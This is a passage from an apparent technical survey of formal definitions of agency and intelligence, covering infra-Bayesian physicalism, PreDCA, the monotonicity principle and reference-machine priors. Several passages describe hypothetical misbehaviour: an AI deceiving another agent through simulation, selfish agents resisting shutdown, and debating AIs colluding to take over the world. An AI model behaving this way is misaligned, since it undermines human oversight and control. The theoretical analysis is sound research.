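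Evolution passes the test in many cases. Suppose a species of moth has wings the colour of tree bark. If the bark had been darker, natural selection would probably have produced darker wings. If wing colour had made no difference to survival, selection would not have responded to the bark. So the moths and the selection process together behave like the mouse, although no single moth can change its colour. Some processes fail the test, such as the formation of a riverbed. The riverbed's shape depends on the rock beneath it, but would do so whatever effects that shape had downstream.

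Where to stop is therefore a choice, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency in general depends on such choices. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which causes we consider, what we accept as a goal and what we count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "trying to keep the room at 20 degrees". The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of it, acknowledging that their method can find different agents depending on which variables the model includes. Their results are still not arbitrary, because once people agree on the variables, an experiment can settle whether the policy adapts.

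Models that use different variables can also be related to one another. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies a learning system made up of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that gives the actor predictions of their rewards. In a detailed model these are two agents, and a standard analysis designed for single agents suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, which seems wrong because the system as a whole does try to influence it. The paper proves that a coarser model, with a single agent that pursues the reward, is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. A programmer and a lookup table might similarly count as one agent, although this would need its own proof.

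The method has most trouble when a creator and its creation want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an "assistance game", in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can only infer from the human's actions. The robot and the human have the same utility function, which violates an assumption of their proof, and the algorithm wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. If a programmer builds a robot that adapts by itself and pursues exactly the programmer's goal, the algorithm cannot distinguish the robot from the programmer. Kenton and colleagues hope that a later version will separate agents with a shared goal.

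## Finding the agent's computation in the physical world

Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to list the variables of a situation before it can identify the agents in it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead starts with an agent's program and a description of a whole physical world, and uses them to determine whether that world runs the program and on which inputs. It then scores the program by comparing its policy with other policies the program might have computed. Kosoy's 2013 and 2014 definitions treated the program as its creator's decision, but this score does not.

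"Physicalism" here means that the description of the world does not give the agent's own viewpoint a special place. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution.

### The cost of a privileged observer

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses must predict its observations. The laws of physics can't do this alone, because they describe fields and particles, not the pixels of a particular camera. The agent also needs *bridge rules*, which specify where it is in the world and how the state of the world determines what it observes. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that physicists look for short, elegant theories, but translating quantum fields into a camera image is extremely complicated. A Cartesian agent favours simple hypotheses, but the correct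 one is not simple because it has to include the bridge rules.

An agent with a universal prior can learn a 1,000-bit rule with only about 1,000 bits of prediction error, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may do much worse. For example, suppose an agent must guess a password and gets no reward until it succeeds. A 10-bit password has 1,024 possibilities and a 20-bit password has about a million, so each extra bit doubles the number of passwords the agent may have to try.

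Bridge rules also make some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. One hypothesis is that physics continues as usual. Another is that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, when a constant of nature doubles. "Every pixel is black" is easy to express in terms of the agent's observations. If the exception adds 10 bits, the second hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, and nothing the agent saw before the towel counts against it. An exception written in terms of particles would have to describe the camera, which would take far more bits.

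A Cartesian agent also can't reason about its own origin. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which is evidence for the theory, and it also makes useful predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's explanation of how the agent came to exist as evidence for that theory.

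Finally, Kosoy and Appel describe an attack by an AI in a hypothetical universe. This AI simulates a Cartesian agent's surroundings in such a way that the simulation needs only very short bridge rules. The agent may then become confident that it is inside the simulation. At a chosen moment, the AI makes the simulated events diverge from the real ones, leading the agent to take an irreversible action that suits the AI. Removing bridge rules takes away the attacker's main advantage, although Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks remain possible.

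### Beliefs about physics and about programs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe across all of time, described in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, and about what every program under consideration outputs. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of these outputs a computational universe. On one list, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, and on another it outputs 42. Most lists are wrong, but an agent with limited computing power can't tell which. (Programs that never stop also get an entry, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.) The beliefs about the physical state and the outputs are connected. For example, if a calculator works, the number on its display matches the entry on the list.

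Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a choice by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 to this agent, so it prefers a guaranteed 0.4. An agent that used the range's average, 0.55, would take the bet.

Sets help with the grain-of-truth problem because the true distribution only has to lie inside the set. The agent's expected result is then at least as good as the worst case it calculated. In the interview, Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits behave in a way the agent hasn't considered. A Bayesian agent's errors on the odd bits can prevent it from ever learning the rule for the even ones. An agent whose hypothesis allows anything on the odd bits can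 still learn the rule.

### Whether a world runs a program

The *bridge transform* takes a joint belief of this kind and determines which programs the world runs. A world runs a program if and only if the world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, when somebody enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the world runs that calculation because the display depends on the answer.

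Kosoy and Appel work through the case of one program with two possible outputs. Suppose that the only physical fact is the colour of a lamp, with these probabilities:

| Program's output | Lamp is green | Lamp is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent doesn't know the program's output, so its hypothesis allows any probability for it. When the world doesn't run the program, the lamp's colour can't depend on the output, so these cases must be consistent with both rows of the table. Among them, the cases with a green lamp can have a total probability of at most 0.2, the limit set by the second row, and those with a red lamp can also have at most 0.2, the limit set by the first. The highest possible probability that the world doesn't run the program, called the upper probability, is therefore 0.4.

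This table could come from a lamp that shows the program's output with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks its colour by a coin toss. If the output is 0, the lamp is green with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as in the table. The upper probability would be 1 if the two rows were identical, and 0 if green always meant 0 and red always meant 1.

This calculation only works because the agent has a set of probabilities for the output rather than a single one. Suppose it gave each output a probability of exactly one half. If the world doesn't run the program in some cases, we could change the output in those cases without changing anything physical. But setting the output to 0 in all those cases, or to 1 in all of them, would raise the probability of that output above one half, which contradicts the agent's belief. The transform would therefore imply that the world always runs the program.

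An agent's knowledge can therefore affect which programs count as running in the world. If 7 × 9 = 63 is certain under a hypothesis, the calculation counts as done under the transform. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes it subjective whether a program is running. They tentatively answer that an agent is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact, the state of its memory does depend on that fact. They leave a proper theory of this for later work.

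### Locating the agent

An agent that has its own source code can use the same test to find itself, with the code taking the place of bridge rules. A program can reconstruct its own code through a technique called quining. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, for example, the agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input. It compares the world in which the program responds by raising its left hand with the world in which it raises its right. If the two worlds differ, some part of the world runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the experience.

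This lets an agent reason about its origins. Its policy makes no difference in worlds that don't run its program, so worlds more likely to run the program have more influence on its choices. Hypotheses with too many copies of the program usually lose influence, because if the world runs the program on every possible input, everything happens whatever the agent does.

A world that runs ten identical copies of the agent on the same input counts the same as a world that runs one. Kosoy tells Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. If two servers in different rooms are two copies, it is unclear whether one server that computes every byte twice to catch errors is also two, or whether thicker wires would change the number. Copies that see different things do count as having separate experiences.

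To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the parts of each hypothesis in which its program's outputs match that policy, and finds the worst expected result among them. Changing the policy changes every run of the program, so in the game between two copies, "cooperate" earns 2 and "defect" earns 1. The theory therefore passes the copied-agent test.

Kosoy and Appel require the outputs to match the policy only on histories that the agent really experiences. A history counts as real if the world also runs the program on every earlier stage of it and the program chooses the actions the history contains. If somebody starts the program with a memory of two days that it never lived through, the agent treats whatever the program does next as a fact about the outside world, not as its own choice. Ordinary sleep does not have this effect, because the rule concerns the sequence of actions and observations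 and does not require the computer to run without a break. If the agent has a separate computer for its calculations, histories in which that computer has reported a false result do not count as real either.

The simplest form of updateless decision theory would also make the agent responsible for runs in which it has false memories. Kosoy and Appel reject this because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. In Tempting Button, one of Alexander and colleagues' extended environments, the simulation changes only the latest observation, so under Kosoy and Appel's rule the agent is still responsible for what it would do if there were a button. But if a simulation feeds the agent a past action it would never have taken, nothing after that point counts. Kosoy and Appel call the rule tentative, and their only result supporting it so far is that a policy's value does not depend on what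 the policy does after impossible histories.

The theory can also describe damage. If an anvil crushes the computer, the world doesn't run the program on histories that extend past that point. If a pill rewrites the code, the result is a different program, and that program's behavior is part of the world.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel prove that their method gives the ordinary Cartesian value when a boundary separates the agent from its environment and nothing simulates the agent on other histories. The two values can differ if a predictor simulates an agent that cares only about its own experiences, because such an agent counts the simulated experience as its own.

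### Goals about computations

Different hypotheses may describe physics in different terms, so an agent can't define its goals in the terms of any one hypothesis. Kosoy's revised 2014 score needed a fixed way of decoding every universe into a grid. Kosoy and Appel instead define goals by which programs the world runs and what those programs output. For example, an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life values worlds that run the game's rules on patterns with many gliders. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and values worlds that run that theory on states with plenty of diamond.

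Under this approach, a perfect simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. Kosoy accepts this in the interview and suggests that it can be liberating, since it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation. But the approach also rules out some ordinary preferences. For example, an agent of this kind can't want chairs in a universe with classical physics and sofas in one with quantum physics, because each universe could simulate the other.

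### Physicalist intelligence

Kosoy and Appel state goals as losses, where lower is better. The physicalist intelligence of a program G is

g(G) = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G)], where π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline.

L(G) is the worst-case expected loss under the policy that the program G actually computes, and L(π) is the loss if G had followed π instead. Both use the same prior over hypotheses. If 1 in 1,024 baseline policies does at least as well as G, the score is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

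For example, suppose an agent chooses between left and right ten times. Only one direction is correct each time, and the loss is the number of mistakes. The baseline is a fair coin toss for each choice, so all 1,024 sequences are equally likely.

| Correct choices | Sequences that do at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |

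If the world gave the same result whatever the agent did, every policy would tie and the agent's physicalist intelligence would be 0, whereas its Legg-Hutter score could still be positive. Physicalist intelligence depends only on the order of the policies, so it separates programs even when their average results differ very slightly. But for the same reason it doesn't measure how much is at stake, and the scores in the table would be the same whether a mistake lost someone a penny or killed them.

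No program can have an infinite score if the baseline includes its own policy. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies but gives every computable policy some probability. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so if the baseline gives a program's policy a probability of 2^(−30), the program scores at most 30 bits.

There is also no obvious physicalist version of AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no source code to look for in the world. Allowing agents that aren't ordinary programs doesn't obviously solve this, because an agent's code determines where it is in the world, so its losses depend on its code as well as its policy. The perfect agent would need code whose policy is the best one for that code, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to show that such code exists. They do expect that programs can reach any finite score by obtaining their own code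 and then searching by brute force for a policy whose loss is very close to the minimum. Proving this will require a version of the theory without a fixed time limit.

Physicalist intelligence fails the creator test. In the game of ten choices, a table that lists the correct answers scores 10 bits, and so does a program that works them out. A baseline that favours simple policies reduces the table's score if the answers follow a simple pattern, such as "always left", because many baseline policies then perform equally well. If the answers have no pattern, the table still gets a high score for knowledge that came from its programmer.

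### How an agent could identify its creators

Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), uses the theory to let an AI find the people who created it and pursue their goals. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she called it the most promising approach to AI alignment she knew of.

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the world would not run the AI's program. If Alice wrote the program, she is a precursor, because nothing would run it if she had not written it. Her parents and anyone else who could have prevented the AI are precursors too, so Kosoy suggests a way to pick out the user from among them. The AI checks whether another agent's random actions at some moment would change what the AI observes, and whether its own random actions would change what that agent observes. The user is roughly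 the precursor for whom both are true soonest after the AI starts.

The definition of a precursor has the same problem as Kosoy's 2014 score. If a hypothesis already implies that Alice writes the program, then "Alice goes sailing" contradicts it, and there is nothing left to evaluate. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave Alice's decision open.

The AI then classifies the precursors. Physicalist intelligence depends on a loss function, so the AI can score a precursor's program against many possible goals. If the program scores very highly on a goal, it probably pursues that goal. The AI can combine these scores with estimates of each precursor's computing power and a rough model of the human brain to decide which precursors are human. If a hypothesis contains a hostile precursor, such as another AI that is simulating the scene, the AI discards that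 hypothesis. It then combines the goals of the human precursors, for instance by a kind of vote, and acts on the result. Changing people's wishes afterwards would not help the AI, because it acts on the wishes its creators had when they created it.

In an assistance game, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm merged a robot and a human who shared a goal. PreDCA could avoid this problem because Alice and her AI are different programs, so they remain separate even if they have exactly the same goal. PreDCA also gives the creator a different role from the one in Kosoy's earlier scores. The agent now has to discover its creator in the world, and the definition of the agent's intelligence does not include her.

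Kosoy lists several weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. Building a good enough classifier would need knowledge from outside computer science, and she had no concrete plan for doing it. An AI that became confident it had identified its precursors correctly would defer to them only as far as their inferred goals required. Humans also have finite scores, so several goals may fit their behaviour about equally well. She suspects one could settle this ambiguity arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously.

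### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In the lamp example, the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 0.4 and may be 0. Kosoy and Appel allow for this because a more detailed description of the world might reveal further computations. Kosoy says in the interview that there might be something smaller than quantum fields that encodes large numbers of suffering people.

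An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore can't effectively want a program not to run. Suppose it loses 1 if the world runs the program. While the lamp in the example is connected, the worst case is that the world certainly runs the program, so the expected loss is 1. If the agent disconnects the lamp, so that its colour no longer depends on the program's output, the worst case is still 1, and the agent has gained nothing. The *monotonicity principle* is that running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's own standards.

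For example, suppose an agent cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green room. Having either experience must be at least as good as having neither, and having both must be at least as good as having just one. More generally, the destruction of everything the agent values is always the worst outcome, and creating another separate world can never do harm on balance.

Under the loss that Kosoy and Appel define for selfish agents, an agent has a strong reason to resist being shut down and never objects to extra copies of itself. They take each life the agent experiences, assume that any missing part would have gone as badly as possible, and count only the life with the lowest loss. Suppose one copy lives out its full life with a loss of 0.3, and another dies halfway, when the worst continuation would have brought its loss to 0.9. The total is 0.3 if only the first copy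 exists, 0.9 if only the second exists, and 0.3 if both do.

The principle also undermines some methods for making AI safe. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and each is supposed to gain what the other loses. But if running more programs is never worse for either AI, their goals can be exactly opposed only when neither cares about anything. Kosoy predicts that they would cooperate to take over the world and then run both AIs' programs on the input "I won the debate".

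People clearly do have preferences that break the principle. They can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. In her review, Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel had offered four possible replies, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no reason to make them so, and they may need a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physical world.
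- The formalism is wrong. One could keep only the cases in which the world runs as few programs as possible, but they expected this to interfere with learning.
- No agent can be certain what follows death. A preference for death over suffering might then reflect a belief that death isn't really the end of all experience.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its strange consequences.

Kosoy later developed the first reply into a design for an AI that treats its user as a privileged observer. The AI's goals can then depend on the user's actions and observations without obeying the principle. But the design again requires bridge rules, this time for the user.

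Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI that followed the principle might still do roughly what people want. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. One exception they give is an AI that serves several users. It could make a world for each, and one user's world might contain atrocities against another user.

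*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) rejects this defence and argues that the problem has a more basic cause than physicalism. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will assume that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of identical people suffering the same torture. If each further copy adds less to the total harm, one more makes almost no difference. For example, if the harm grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first copy adds 1, but one more after 10^20 adds only about 0.00000000005. The agent does not assume that quarks also contain children eating ice cream, so it counts the ice cream as worth more than the added harm and chooses to create and torture the person.

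Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be simulated somewhere. She and Appel made that assumption because it makes the theory behave well when an agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Another commenter proposed a different fix, in which the worst case pulls outcomes towards what random changes would produce. Random changes usually make a city worse, but random damage improves a minefield, so always assuming the worst gives the wrong intuition about minefields.

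### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with all its mathematics, develops the repair that she and Appel had been reluctant to adopt. It replaces the original bridge transform with a conservative one, under which the world doesn't run a program unless the hypothesis requires it to. The new transform starts from the cases in which the world runs as little as possible, then adds only those needed to keep the hypothesis consistent.

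The table uses the lamp example to show the difference. It gives the worst-case expected loss for an agent that loses 1 if the world runs the program, and for one that loses 1 if the world doesn't run it.

| Theory | Lamp | Loss if the agent dislikes the program | Loss if the agent likes the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As in the example | 1 | 0.4 |
| Original | Disconnected | 1 | 1 |
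| Non-monotonic | As in the example | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Non-monotonic | Disconnected | 0 | 1 |

Under the new version, an agent that dislikes the program can reduce its loss from 0.6 to 0 by disconnecting the lamp. A selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to judge its situation by the luckiest copy. This supports Kosoy's reply to the ice-cream example, because the new version still uses sets of distributions and worst cases but does not impose the principle.

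The new version keeps a consistency rule, under which a hypothesis can't include a confident belief about a program's output unless the world runs the program. The agent may still have partial knowledge of the output if the program isn't run. For example, it can work out that an experience would be unpleasant for a person without simulating that person in detail. An agent that cares about simulated suffering therefore has a reason to rely on rough reasoning.

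With this repair, learning something can introduce a possibility that the agent had ruled out when it knew less, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the world does not run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world does run it. Kosoy thinks the old principle still expresses a truth about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can never be confident that one is not.

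Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, partly because under it a physical theory has no meaning until someone combines it with beliefs about computations. PreDCA has developed into a proposal called computational superimitation. She hopes people will eventually build superintelligent AI on some version of this proposal, after much more theoretical work and tests on smaller models.

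### Quantum physics and learning

The original theory describes a universe with a definite physical state, but quantum mechanics doesn't give every measurable quantity a definite value at once. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) outlines a way to apply the theory anyway, while calling the framework "still somewhat tentative". It uses a hypothesis that gives each measurable quantity, taken separately, the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts, and allows every possible correlation between the quantities. Kosoy had described the idea earlier, in her interview with Filan. She believed she could prove that the bridge transform then recovers the usual predictions, but had worked out the details only in simple cases. If this works in general, a physicalist agent could locate its program in a world with realistic physics.

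*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a theory of learning as the largest remaining gap. A high physicalist intelligence means that a program does well under a given prior, but nobody has proved how quickly such an agent would learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy told Filan that it should be possible to guarantee that if a harmless experiment that takes few resources would reveal which world the agent is in, the agent's loss will be about as low as if it had known from the start.

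Many worlds contain traps, so no agent can safely learn everything about physics by trial and error. Kosoy has sketched a definition in which the agent learns about mathematics instead. A learning module first runs thought experiments on a simulator, then writes a program for a separate controller, which acts in the world. With enough computing time, the learner should do almost as well as if it had already known the relevant outputs. But the definition ignores the side effects of running the thought experiments. This is reasonable for a computer in a well-cooled room, but not in Soares's Heating Up game, where the heat from a long search destroys the prizes.

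## Fixing the reference machine, the interpreter and the reward

Physicalist intelligence and most of the other scores depend on a prior over hypotheses. These priors favour short programs, but a program's length depends on which reference machine runs it.

The choice of reference machine can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent. In the first worked example, three environments had complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and agent B beat agent A by 0.3125 to 0.281. Another machine could give the same environments complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits.

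| Environment | New weight | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Third | 0.03125 | 0.0156 | 0.03125 |
| Total | | 0.516 | 0.344 |

A now leads, although neither agent has changed. The new machine simply puts more weight on the only environment where A does better.

This can happen despite the *invariance theorem*, which states that an object's complexities on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant number of bits, roughly the length of an interpreter that runs one machine's programs on the other. In the example, no complexity changed by more than one bit, and that was enough to reverse the order. Interpreters between real programming languages are much longer, and a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

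The theorem is more useful for prediction. A predictor with a universal prior makes a limited number of mistakes on a computable sequence, and changing the machine adds at most a constant to that limit, which hardly matters if the sequence is long enough. An intelligence score is a weighted sum, so there is no long run in which the effect of the weights could fade. Legg and Hutter accepted that a new machine can change which agent ranks higher, but found that natural choices of machine had little effect on the order of some simple agents.

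*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The choice of reference machine determines which environments those are. In the extreme case Hibbard describes, one can choose a machine that gives any single environment enough weight to fix an agent's score to within any desired margin. For example, if one environment has 99.9% of the weight, all the others together can change the score by at most 0.001.

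### Priors that mislead the agent

AIXI also uses a reference machine to form its own beliefs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct reference machines that make AIXI behave badly.

Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose it has two possible actions, pressing a left button or a right button. Every program on the machine begins with a string of m bits, and wherever the string has a 1, the machine swaps the two actions at that step. All the strings have the same length, so they have equal weight. For every world where the left button gives a reward, there is an equally likely one where the right button does. The agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does, so every policy is optimal and has the same Legg-Hutter score. This machine is clearly unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits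 or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent cares about later steps.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling. It can be built for any computable policy, such as "do nothing". The prior gives a very high weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. Suppose the agent is about 99% sure that it lives in such a world, and expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing. Its expected reward from any other action is at most about 0.01, so it does nothing. Its observations can't correct the belief, because they would be the same in the normal world until the agent departs from the policy.

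Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The prior's threat of low future reward fails if the agent cares only about its next reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from taking any action.

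These constructions also affect the score. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only when its beliefs and the test use the same machine.

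An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, which Wyeth and colleagues used for unknown games. But exploring more changes the agent without changing the weights in the score. Exploration can also be fatal, as in the example of AIQI and the anvil.

### Choosing a better machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, measured by its states and symbols. This would exclude many machines built to favour a particular policy. However, this measure of simplicity depends on one formalism, the Turing machine, and another might give a different answer. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a formalism. He let the length of the interpreter between two machines determine how likely one is to simulate the other. He then looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave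 unchanged, but none exists.

Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Someone still has to choose the standard, and this rule may not exclude dogmatic priors. If the agent departs from its dogma only when it expects less than 0.01 from following it, running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to encode the standard machine, the favoured policy and the threshold, but a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to its length.

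*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) considers how the choice of reference machine affects which agents score well. If the machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, agents that handle lists well will score higher. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would give more weight to problems like those in the real world. This seems the most attractive option for embedded agents, since their hardware is also part of the physical world. It would make intelligence relative to worlds like ours, which many people would accept, but such a machine is much harder to build.

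Agents could also train before the test. Legg and Veness expect very powerful agents to score highly on any reference machine if they can first practise on samples of its environments. For prediction, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends placing existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the sequence to be predicted. The choice of machine matters mainly for short sequences, and the added knowledge makes every sequence long.

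In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe a predictor that can look up everything its user already knows, including interpreters for other programming languages, so a short pointer is enough to switch to a better language. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. For example, if its code contains 50 bits of such information, it can do better by at most about 50 bits in total, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

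Kosoy has similarly claimed that a rich innate model makes the choice of machine matter less for her own scores. In the example of A and B, whether this works depends on which environments the model rules out. If it rules out the first, B scores higher on every machine, because B earns more in both of the others. If it rules out only the third, the ranking still depends on the machine, and A scores higher whenever the first environment has more than twice the weight of the second.

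Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem is about prediction and doesn't automatically extend to agents that choose their own actions. A dogmatic prior can fit everything that has happened so far and still predict disaster if the agent tries something new. An innate model could rule this out only by describing the results of untried actions. The score would then depend less on the machine and more on the model, so two creators with different models could still disagree.

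### Whether software has a performance of its own

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. He argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. If a program outputs a 1, for example, one robot may press a button and another may release it. He calls the mistake of judging software by itself *computational dualism*, after Descartes's dualism. In his notation, a program f₁ affects the world f₃ only through an interpreter f₂. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), which cannot be attributed to f₁ alone.

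This is correct about program text. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter already illustrates it, since the better rule for reading addresses depends on the speed of the machine. But Leike and Hutter's results are weaker support than Bennett suggests, because their reference machine sets the weights of environments and doesn't carry out the agent's actions. Even if we scored a complete robot with fixed hardware, its rank could still change with those weights. Legg and Hutter also score policies, which already specify the actions that reach the environment, so the interpreter that produced them has no further effect on the score.

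Bennett's alternative treats cognition as part of the environment. It starts with a set of possible states of the world, and a fact is the set of states in which it is true. Bennett calls a chosen finite vocabulary of facts, such as those about one computer, an *abstraction layer*. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together, and its completions are all the statements that contain it, including itself. A task specifies some statements as inputs and some of their completions as correct outputs. A policy is also a statement, and it is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs.

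Suppose a lamp is red or blue, a lever is left or right, and the vocabulary contains only these four facts. An agent learns from one example that when the lamp is red, the lever should be left. The policies "lever left" and "lamp red and lever left" both fit this example. Bennett's rule is to choose the *weakest* correct policy, the one with the most completions. "Lever left" has three, because it can stand alone or go with either colour, while the other policy has one. The weaker policy also applies when the lamp is blue, a case the agent hasn't seen.

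Bennett's main formal claim is that if all tasks are equally likely, no rule for choosing between policies learns more efficiently from examples than this one. He takes this as an objective upper limit on intelligence within a given abstraction layer. How useful intelligence is for a task then depends on how much the correct policies differ in weakness. In the lamp example, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer, but more limited, than theorists have supposed.

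However, the definition of a correct policy given above does not support this claim. Once we fix the inputs, each policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs. If the inputs are "red" and "blue", "lever left" is correct when left is the only right answer for both colours. The more specific policy is correct when blue has no right answer at all. If all tasks are equally likely, the two policies are equally likely to be correct, so weakness gives no advantage. Weakness does help if we add a convention, which may be reasonable, that a policy also succeeds when it permits every correct output along with some wrong ones. "Lever left" then succeeds in two of the tasks that fit the example, and the specific policy in one.

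Ebtekar and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and the learner has seen three inputs that each map to themselves. If all functions are equally likely at the start, all 19 values are still equally likely for a fourth input, because each fits the same number of the remaining functions. To predict that value, the learner must start by favouring some functions over others. The uniform distribution, which Bennett considers impartial, therefore makes learning impossible.

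The number of completions also depends on which facts the vocabulary includes. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity is an artefact of abstraction and reflects the form of a description more than its function. This is a good reason to distrust program length. But the number of completions depends on an abstraction too, so counting them replaces the choice of reference machine with a choice of vocabulary.

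### Where the reward comes from

A definition also has to specify what counts as success. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition and prefers those based on prediction. Accurate predictions may be useless to the agent, so Chen adds the ability to benefit from them, but someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit.

Legg and Hutter let each environment supply its own rewards. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) proposes deriving the reward from the environment's dynamics, so that nobody has to supply a goal. Intervention complexity depends on a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. McCane argues that it has five natural properties, including universality, minimality and a preference for achievement, and that it provides a canonical reward for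 each resource. McCane then divides intelligence into competence, which compares the agent's performance with the best possible, and learning efficiency, which is how quickly competence improves with experience.

The choice of resource can change which of two tasks counts as harder. Opening a safe with a ten-digit code takes only ten key presses, but a program that opens it on the first attempt has to contain about 33 bits of information about the code. Pressing one key 1,000 times takes many more actions, but a very short program can do it. The second task is therefore harder if we count actions, while the first is probably harder if we count program length. McCane also proves that the measure can be computed in polynomial time if we count actions, but is uncomputable without an oracle if we count program length. McCane interprets the gap between the versions with and without an oracle as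 the information that learning has to supply.

So intervention complexity replaces an arbitrary reward with a choice between resources. Anyone who chooses program length also needs a reference machine. The proposal may still be useful where nobody has specified a goal, but if a programmer wants the safe to stay shut, no general measure of effort can reveal that.

### Agents that tie at zero

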